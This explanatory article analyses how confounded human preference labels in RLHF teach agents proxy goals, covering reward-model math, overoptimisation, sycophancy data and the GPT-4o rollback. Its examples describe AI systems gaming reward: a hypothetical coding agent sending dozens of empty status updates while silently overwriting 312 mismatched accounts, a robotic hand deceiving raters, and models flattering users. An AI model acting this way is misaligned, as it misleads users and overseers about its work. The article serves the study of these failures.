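# Confounded human feedback and proxy goals in preference-trained agents

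## How agents are trained on human preferences, and what a confound is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a formula for it. Raters compare two outputs and pick the better one, a statistical model learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well under that model. By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Developers also use preferences to train agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and reporting to a user.

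Raters seldom give a reason for picking one behaviour over another, and good qualities usually appear alongside other features. The *intended value* is the quality the trainer wants the agent to care about, and a *correlate* is a feature that tends to accompany it in the data. If the agent comes to pursue a correlate instead of the intended value, that correlate is a *proxy goal*. A *confound* is any influence on the raters' choices that makes a correlate look like the intended value, or makes it unclear which of the two the training rewards.

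### An agent that sends many updates

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an agent to do software jobs that run for hours, such as moving a billing service to a new database. Raters read two records of the agent doing the same job and choose the run they would rather have had. The intended value is that the agent keeps them informed and able to correct it, which the raters want. They also like frequent updates. In the first record, the agent sends fourteen messages, including one that warns that 312 customer accounts differ between the old and new databases and asks which version to keep. In the second, it sends three messages and overwrites those accounts without mentioning them. The raters choose the first record.

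They are right to, but someone who just likes getting frequent messages would make the same choice. After thousands of such comparisons, the trained agent sends sixty messages per job, nearly all of them like "still running tests", and never mentions the mismatched accounts.

In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), programmers working with coding agents wanted timely status notifications, but some found continuous ones distracting. One tool announced that it needed the user's approval for a command but then kept announcing "Progress", so users could not tell it was waiting for them. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) points out that the field has no clear account of which metrics would show whether an agent's unprompted behaviour is useful or merely active.

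### From comparisons to a trained agent

Training starts with people comparing examples of an agent's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method with agents that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which clip they preferred, or said that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. The record of which behaviour a rater preferred is called a *preference label*.

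Software agents produce far longer material. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes preference pairs built from complete records of agents' work. AI judges score the records, and human annotators check a sample. A person reading hours of work will miss things, and updates are among the easiest parts to notice. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that raters judged from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference.

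Next comes the *reward model*, which gives each behaviour a score, fitted to the labels. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two behaviours, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. The researcher Nathan Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for his course on RLHF, that almost everyone trains on pairwise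 choices in this way. He also stresses that helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotator's psychology and the interface all go into the one number. The score for the fourteen-message record doesn't show how much is due to the warning and how much to the chatter.

The last step adjusts the *policy*, the agent's way of choosing behaviour, so that it scores highly. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

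KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near behaviour on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

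The penalty slows the drift towards a proxy goal but doesn't prevent it. Under this objective, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that padding a record with forty empty updates adds one point to its score. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the padded record against an otherwise identical unpadded one by about 7.4 if β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

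Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the reward of a behaviour equals β × log(its probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on the labels, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), is simpler, but it learns from the same labels, so a labeller's liking for updates can still reach the policy.

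### Four situations that share a name

Researchers use the word "confounding" loosely. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) calls the length of an answer a confounding factor. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) says length confounds an evaluation because longer answers may receive systematically different judgements, but leaves the reason open. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) labels surface features such as length a "spurious mediator" and then speaks of "surface-feature confounding". In statistics, confounders and mediators are different. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, whereas a mediator lies on the causal path between them. The broad sense of "confound" used for preference training covers at least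 four situations, and a trainer should want something different in each.

In the strict sense, a confound requires *a hidden common cause*. Suppose the company collects comparisons from its own engineers, who each give the agent a job and judge two attempts at it. Engineers who maintain live systems assign risky jobs, on which the attempts differ widely in how many updates they contain. These engineers worry when the agent is silent, so they choose the attempt with more updates. Engineers who build throwaway prototypes assign short jobs, on which both attempts contain few updates, and they would find frequent updates annoying. Nearly all the evidence about updates therefore comes from people who like them, and the reward model predicts that everyone does. The hidden common cause is the engineer's role, which affects both how much the attempts differ in updates and which attempt the engineer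 chooses.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. They tested the problem on a public data set in which some prompts call for help and others try to provoke harmful behaviour. When a simulated rater's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) always matched the type of prompt in training, three different reward models scored just below 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, close to chance. Accuracy improved as the match became less consistent. Real data can have the same structure. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes reward signals drawn from senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant during their daily work, where the person who sets the task also judges the result. The trainer should attribute the live-systems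 engineers' taste for updates to the right people rather than remove it, by recording each rater's role or objective and fitting preferences accordingly. Assigning jobs at random breaks the link between role and records, but raters still differ, and averaging their preferences would obscure those differences.

Sometimes *raters value the correlate for its own sake*. They find a busy feed reassuring and would choose it even if it told them nothing. Their labels are accurate records of what they like, but each label combines a preference for being informed with a preference for the busy feed. Asking the same person twice won't reveal this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and that someone who consistently uses one meaning will look perfectly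 reliable. A rater who takes "keeps me informed" to mean "messages me often" would look reliable too.

The trainer has to decide what to reward here, and better statistics cannot replace that decision. Liking updates is harmless, and an agent might reasonably provide them to users who want them, as long as they never excuse a missing warning. If the labels are supposed to measure only whether the user was informed, the trainer has to say so in the instructions. In *PADMÉ* (2026), for example, annotators compare two agent conversations on a single named criterion and ignore everything else, even if the agent in the winning conversation failed at the task.

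In another situation *the correlate merely accompanies the value in this particular data set*. Say the records come from two versions of the agent. The newer one keeps a plan page that the user can open and edit at any time, and it also happens to post routine status lines. Raters choose it for the plan page and do not care about the status lines, but the two nearly always arrive together. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) traces such pairings to a shared cause behind both features or to biases in data collection. It defines *reward misidentification* as learning a reward that predicts held-out labels well and yet produces poor behaviour once a policy optimises it. (Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the right one only in training.)

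The overlap between a confound and quality can be nearly total. In the comparisons behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one of higher constructed quality 99.3% of the time, while human judges picked the better output only 66.9% of the time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy was 67.6% on similar data but fell to 57.8% on data where the correlation was negative. Models trained on data with no correlation scored 69.3% and 64.5%, respectively. Collecting more labels of the same kind may not fix this problem.

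Here the trainer should want the correlate to add no reward by itself. For length, the goal in *One Bias After Another* (2026) is a reward model in which length makes no difference when correctness stays fixed, rather than one that is neutral about length overall. For the agent, two records that leave the user equally well informed and equally able to step in should score the same, however many status lines each contains.

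A trainer who has learned to distrust correlates is most likely to make a mistake when *the correlate is how the benefit reaches the user*. The user learned about the 312 accounts from an update. Without that update, the user would have lost the chance to object, whereas deleting the status lines in the plan-page example would leave the user knowing just as much as before. Length is partly a means of providing value too, because people often favour more detailed answers and detail takes space, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges about its own attempt to remove length from the score.

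Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of education on the risk of breast cancer. In the simulation, education reduces smoking, which raises the risk, but education also raises the risk by other routes. The total effect was an increase of 2 percentage points. Holding smoking constant raised the estimate to 13 points, because it removed the only route by which education lowered the risk. Forcing a reward model to ignore updates altogether similarly removes the route by which useful updates earn credit. There is some evidence that this kind of correction does harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of weakening the link between score and length more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. The trainer should want updates to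 earn credit only for what they tell the user in time to act on it.

One data set can contain all four situations, and the correlation between updates and approval looks much the same in each. Schuler and colleagues warn that statistical analysis generally cannot establish which role a variable plays, so the analyst has to specify it from knowledge of the context. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, even a follow-up that reversed which output was longer did not separate a bias towards length from a liking for substance, since the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis.

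### Random noise is a different problem

Raters also make simple mistakes, such as misreading a record or pressing the wrong key. The standard models allow for this. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Such errors weaken a measured preference but don't reverse it. If 80% of raters truly prefer the record with the warning and 30% of labels then flip at random, that record still wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

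Reward models are robust to label noise of this kind. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public data sets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%, so the models lost more confidence than accuracy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted when noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

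A bias towards the correlate has a different effect. Suppose raters pick the chattier record in 30% of comparisons regardless of content, and judge the rest on content. Take a pair in which raters judging on content would prefer the quieter record 60% of the time. The chattier record now wins 58% of comparisons (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), so the ranking is reversed. Collecting more labels makes the 58% estimate more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

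Whether a rater effect is noise or a confound depends on its pattern. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this distinction to strain and distress among annotators, an effect they propose but have not yet measured. The effect averages out if it varies independently between people and over time, around a stable preference. If working conditions push judgements the same way for a long period, it survives averaging and can enter the reward. In the database comparisons, tired raters who click at random would add noise. Raters would add a confound if a run of bad outages had left them anxious and they all now favoured the chattier agent. Inconsistency among raters is not necessarily random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it leaned in a consistent direction in two data sets of human ratings, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators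 reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

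## Why preference labels may not separate a value from its correlate

Suppose the reward model scores a record of the agent's work by a weighted sum, a × v + b × u, where v is how well the record keeps the user informed and u is the number of updates in it, both in standard deviations from their averages. The weights matter once the agent can send empty updates, because a large b rewards it for sending them. A trainer with only preference labels may be unable to recover a and b, or may get very precise but wrong estimates of them.

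### Features that always move together

If v and u always change by the same amount, a record that is one unit higher in informedness is also one unit higher in updates. Its score is then higher by a + b, and under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that a rater prefers it depends only on that difference. The probability is 73% when a = 1 and b = 0, but also when a = 0 and b = 1, or when a = 3 and b = −2. Each possible label for such records has the same probability under all these weights, so even with a million labels the trainer could learn only the sum a + b, not a and b separately.

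The weights give different predictions for kinds of records that are missing from the data. If two records inform the user equally well but one has two extra units of updates, the one with more updates should win 50% of the time with weights (1, 0), 88% with (0, 1) and 2% with (3, −2).

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the usual condition for recovering a linear reward from comparisons: the feature differences between the compared records must span the whole feature space. With two features, updates and informedness, the ratio between their differences can't be the same in every pair. Otherwise, several rewards fit the feedback equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls these rewards the feasible set and proposes choosing the option that does best under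 the worst-case reward in the set. Here, updates and informedness differ by equal amounts in the training data, so the set contains every pair of weights with the right sum. The only change sure to be an improvement raises both by equal amounts.

Ordinary training does not take this precaution and selects one reward in the set for reasons unrelated to the labels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of comparisons in which an object's size matters and its colour always corresponds to its size. A reward model can reach zero training error by using colour alone. Simple features may have an advantage, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly on features such as length. Counting messages is also simple, whereas judging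 whether the user learned about the 312 mismatched accounts requires understanding the job.

Perfect correlation is rare in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that a strong but imperfect correlation is a statistical difficulty that enough data can in principle overcome. In a linear fit, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 2.8 when ρ is 0.8 and about 50 when ρ is 0.99, so at 0.99 the trainer would need roughly fifty times as many comparisons to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated features. This argument assumes that the reward model measures both features without error.

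### How the reward model comes to overvalue updates

Now suppose v and u have a correlation of 0.8 and the rater's utility is v + 0.2u, so the rater likes updates but cares five times as much about being informed. The reward model can count updates exactly, but it has to infer informedness from the text of a long record. It observes only m = v + noise, where the noise is independent of everything else and has a variance of 1, the same as v. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that raters report their utility as a number and the trainer fits the weights by least squares.

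Least squares makes the prediction errors uncorrelated with both m and u, which gives two equations:

2a + 0.8b = 1.16

0.8a + b = 1

The coefficients on the left are the variance of m (2), the variance of u (1) and their covariance (0.8). The right-hand sides are the covariances of the rater's utility with m and with u. The solution is a ≈ 0.26 and b ≈ 0.79. The reward model therefore gives updates three times the weight of measured informedness, although the rater values updates a fifth as much as informedness. If the features are normally distributed, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to choices instead multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

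Two statistical biases explain the result. *Omitted-variable bias* occurs when a model lacks a relevant feature and attributes its effect to a correlated one. If the reward model could not observe informedness at all, its weight on updates would be 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, where 0.2 reflects the rater's own liking for updates and 0.8 reflects what updates indicate about informedness. If it had a perfect measurement of informedness, the weight would be 0.2.

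*Measurement error* puts the model somewhere between these extremes. Once u is known, the remaining variance of v is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The remaining variance of m is 1.36, because m also contains the noise. Only a fraction λ = 0.36/1.36 ≈ 0.26 of what m adds is real information, so least squares gives m that weight and makes up for the rest through updates:

a = λ ≈ 0.26

b = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − λ) ≈ 0.2 + 0.59 = 0.79

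Hiring raters who don't care about updates would remove the 0.2 but leave the 0.59. The 0.59 is most of the weight on updates, and it arises because the reward model measures informedness poorly.

A test of predictive accuracy would favour the wrong weights, which explain 81% of the variance in the rater's utility. Updates alone explain 74%. The rater's own weights, 1 and 0.2, would explain only 26% if the trainer applied them to the noisy measurement, because the prediction would then include all the noise.

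Social scientists meet the same problem when they try to show that one trait matters after controlling for another. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found that false-positive rates were highest, in some cases approaching 100%, when samples were large and measurements were moderately reliable. In the example, m is moderately reliable because half of its variance is real, so an analyst with a large enough sample would become almost certain that the indifferent rater likes updates.

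### What optimisation does to these weights

Training pushes the policy towards high scores. As before, the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Assume that under the starting policy v and u are independent and normally distributed with unit variance, so the agent can send more updates without informing the user any better, and vice versa. Assume also that the agent can't control the measurement noise and that the true value of a record is v − 0.1u². A few extra updates then do little harm, but the harm grows quickly as more messages make the warnings harder to find.

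For normal variables, the reweighting moves each average by its weight divided by β and leaves the spread unchanged. The change in average true value is therefore

0.265/β − 0.1 × (0.788/β)².

| β | Change in informedness | Change in updates | Change in reward-model score | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.26 | +0.79 | +0.69 | +0.20 |
| 0.47 | +0.56 | +1.68 | +1.47 | +0.28 |
| 0.25 | +1.06 | +3.15 | +2.77 | +0.06 |
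| 0.1 | +2.65 | +7.88 | +6.91 | −3.6 |

The benefit from better information grows in proportion to 1/β, and the harm from extra updates grows in proportion to 1/β². As β falls, true value rises at first because the harm is tiny near the usual number of updates. True value peaks at β ≈ 0.47 and drops below its starting level at β ≈ 0.23, while the score keeps rising. At β = 0.1, the agent keeps its user better informed than at any earlier point in the table, but the average number of updates is nearly eight standard deviations above normal.

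This pattern requires harm that grows nonlinearly with updates. If extra updates did no harm, true value would rise indefinitely, though only about a quarter as fast as with a weight of 1 on informedness. If each unit of updates did a constant 0.4 units of harm, true value would fall from the start.

The result also depends on the agent being able to separate the two features. If the starting policy had kept the correlation of 0.8, pursuing updates would also have brought a good deal of real information. True value would then have changed by about +0.80, +1.98 and −1.0 at β = 1, 0.25 and 0.1, so the decline would have come later and been milder.

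The fall in true value, by contrast, does not depend on the rater liking updates. With the indifferent rater's weights of 0.26 and 0.59, true value still drops by 0.8 at β = 0.1, whereas with weights of 1 and 0.2 it would rise by 9.6 at the same β. If the agent could also influence the noise, for instance by writing reports that look informative, the score would rise further with no gain in true value.

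### Overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers call this failure *reward overoptimisation*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse at the same task on new ones. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning reward, but earning more reward no longer brings it closer to the goal.

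Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

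The gold score rose and then fell. It followed d × (A − B × d) for best-of-n and d × (A − B × log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and A and B are constants fitted to the results. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

In the example of the updates, the change in true value is about d × (0.45 − 0.18d), which has the same form as the best-of-n formula. This follows from assuming normal distributions and a quadratic cost, so it is weak evidence about real reward models. Gao and colleagues nevertheless explain their curves in a similar way. They attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to behaviour outside the proxy's training data, as when longer answers were always better in training but eventually stop being so. Under their assumptions,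 independent noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's growth but never reverse it. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

Later work found the same pattern in training without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The decline can begin in these methods before the first pass through the data is complete, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

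A flawed reward does not have to make true reward rise and then fall during optimisation, although Lambert's warning that overoptimisation is "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" is sound in practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly. It also cites an analysis in which true reward could improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the error favours the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

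### The direction in which rater bias pushes the agent

The covariance between a behaviour and the reward captures exactly this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied language models that agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour. Let g be such a measure, for example 1 if a record contains more than thirty updates and 0 if it does not. With β as used here (theirs is the inverse), moving from the starting policy to the best policy changes the average of g by

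Cov(g, exp(reward/β)) / average of exp(reward/β),

where the covariance and the average are both those of the starting policy. Under weak optimisation, this is close to Cov(g, reward)/β. Heavy updating therefore becomes more common if the starting policy's heavily updated records score higher, on average, than its other records. The size of the effect also depends on how often the starting policy behaves in this way. If it always or never sends more than thirty updates, there is nothing to amplify.

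In the linear example, the reward's covariances with informedness and updates are 0.26 and 0.79, which determine how far each one moved. A lemma in the same paper also explains the peak in true value. As optimisation continues, the average of any quantity changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward under the *current* policy. True value's covariance with the reward starts at 0.26, shrinks as updates accumulate and reaches zero at β ≈ 0.47. Beyond that point, the records with the highest rewards tend to have below-average true value.

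Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters' preferences. Only comparisons between a response that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't can create a gap in reward between the two kinds of response. Over these pairs, they average the log-odds that raters prefer the response with the behaviour. If Bradley-Terry describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If Bradley-Terry is only approximate, a positive average still implies a positive gap if the average exceeds a bound set by the model's error.

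A count of wins can be misleading. Suppose heavily updated records win 60% of the time in 95% of the mixed comparisons. In the other 5%, they conceal a disaster and win only once in 10,000. They win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (about −0.08), so weak optimisation would make heavy updating less common. Strong optimisation can also push in the opposite direction from weak optimisation, because a few responses with extreme scores dominate the exponential.

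To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling from a different model made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The agreeing and correcting responses were generated with different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The result is still good evidence that the sign of the reward gap predicts whether agreement becomes more or less common, even for a model that did not write the scored responses.

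### When more data, more raters or a larger model help

More comparisons help a reward model that is still learning what the labels contain. Gao and colleagues saw little improvement over chance below about 2,000 comparisons and steady gains beyond that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* puts the best achievable gain at roughly the square root of log M or of the KL divergence allowed, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by about 40%. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments supported very slow growth in the gain, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root.

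In both studies, another reward model supplied the labels. The later study also included experiments with random label errors, but neither study included a bias shared by raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. In the linear example, the weight of 0.79 on updates already assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind would not lower it. If v and u were uncorrelated in the training records, the weight would be 0.2, even with the same noisy measurement.

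New comparisons of the agent's current behaviour can also help, because raters would then see the records with far too many updates. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times while the agent trains should raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. Each further round therefore adds less, and retraining does not remove the part of the loss that comes from noise in the proxy.

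Adding raters reduces the effect of independent mistakes but not of a shared bias. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters make a fifth of the labels under conditions that raise their preference for one kind of response by 15 percentage points. This shifts the overall preference by 3 points, however many raters there are. If the overall preference started at 50%, the reward difference grows by 0.12, which multiplies the odds of that response by about 3.3 at β = 0.1. Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

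Changing who rates the answers may help more than adding raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt.

A larger reward model helps if it more accurately detects when the user has been informed. In the example, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.78 and 0.37, and true value at β = 0.1 rises by 6.4 instead of falling by 3.6. The decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments was also milder with larger proxy reward models.

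A larger reward model cannot remove the 0.2 that reflects the rater's own taste, or separate features that always vary together in the data. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts to the smaller ones. Those models also differed in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The similar shares are still consistent with a bias in the labels, which a more capable model would learn more faithfully.

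## Listing the correlated preferences that may be in the data

The trainer in those calculations already knew to count updates. In practice, trainers aren't told which feature to count, and they can't measure or correct for one that no one has thought of. So the first step, before fitting a reward model, is to list everything that might change a rater's choice even if the intended value stayed the same.

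To draw it up, the trainer reads a few dozen pairs of records together with the raters' instructions and the rating screen, and looks for influences in four places:

- the output, such as its length or tone
- the rater, such as personal taste or tiredness
- the situation, such as who set the task and why
- the interface, such as what the screen shows first

Each entry should state how the preference would affect the choice, why it would correlate with the intended value in this data set, and how to measure it. The list should also include the intended value, since its effect would otherwise be attributed to the correlated preferences through omitted-variable bias.

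The next step is to estimate how often a suspect and the intended value favour different records. If raters like both and make no mistakes, a reward model with the wrong positive weights still ranks every pair correctly when the two agree, so the pairs where they conflict provide most of the information about the weights. When the differences between records are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate that conflicts make up 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of the pairs, which is half at a correlation of zero but only 14% at 0.9. Suspects with few conflicts deserve attention first, because the labels contain the least information about them.

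Asking a language model to explain the labels afterwards is a poor substitute for this work. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on how people compare chatbots, researchers showed a model people's choices and had it explain them. They turned the explanations into features, such as citing named sources or committing to a recommendation, then rescored them with the choices hidden. Adding the rescored features made predictions of the choices 1.4 percentage points worse.

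### Length, confidence and agreement in chat answers

Most of the evidence about outputs comes from chat answers rather than records of agents' work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group check the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the request's content did.

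The researchers then gave language models hidden instructions to write either confidently or cautiously. They compared the crowdworkers' reports of factual errors with their own careful checks of a smaller sample.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
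| Write confidently | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed errors in every condition, and they ranked the three conditions in the opposite order to the researchers. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to produce shorter answers, with fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in cautious texts, but not why crowdworkers found so few in confident ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but the gap is large enough that any trainer who relies on quick human judgements should list confident tone as a possible correlated preference.

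Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive texts were better or whether good texts seemed more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. This is only weak evidence about the effect of training, because the models differed in many other ways.

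Quality scores in the same study rose with length until repetition became a problem. The 2026 data from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, look different. People in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and then picked the better one. A language model scored features of the conversations, and the researchers related those scores to 49,383 votes on 51 models. The table gives the factor by which a model's odds of winning change when it scores one standard deviation higher than its opponent on a feature.

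| Feature | All votes pooled | After allowing for each model's overall strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Longer answers were slightly less likely to win. One possible reason is that newer models already write past the point at which extra length helps. Whatever the reason, a trainer who assumed that raters favour length would have had the direction wrong for these people. (Methods for removing a length bias come later, under correcting the reward model.)

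Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy, did help answers win. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already observed sycophancy in several commercial assistants and found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to win in existing preference data. In Prolific's data, a factor of 1.12 means that the more sycophantic answer wins about 53% of otherwise even comparisons. With the pooled factor of 1.33, it would win 57%.

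Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to differences between models, specifically to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. This explanation is hard to follow because sycophancy concentrated in weak models should lower the pooled effect. The adjusted figure is still the better guide to what raters reward in an answer, though it relies on a language model's judgments of sycophancy rather than an experiment that varied only sycophancy.

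In training at β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of giving the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal answers by about 3 if the reward model had learned the adjusted effect, and by about 17 if it had learned the pooled effect.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days after users complained about its flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that even desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. It also admitted, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

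OpenAI said in a follow-up that the April 25 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of OpenAI's primary reward signal, according to the part of the follow-up that Futurism quotes.

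A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in this kind of rater. Before launch, OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who enjoy flattery would raise both the training reward and the test results, so good results could not rule out that the model had learned to flatter.

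According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers at OpenAI found the model slightly "off", but positive results from users persuaded the company to launch it. The testers had been asked to focus on tone and style, with no explicit instructions about sycophancy. A written list of suspect preferences would have given them something specific to look for.

The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs data, because OpenAI thought each of the changes may have played a part and presented its explanation as an early assessment. The episode does show how a company can add a plausible source of feedback, see good results and still ship a model it soon has to withdraw.

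### When people's goals shape both the task and the choice

Possible confounders in the situation, such as the role of the engineers who maintain live systems, are easy to overlook because they can't be seen in a single pair of outputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's case study measures how the damage grows as raters' objectives become more strongly linked to their prompts.

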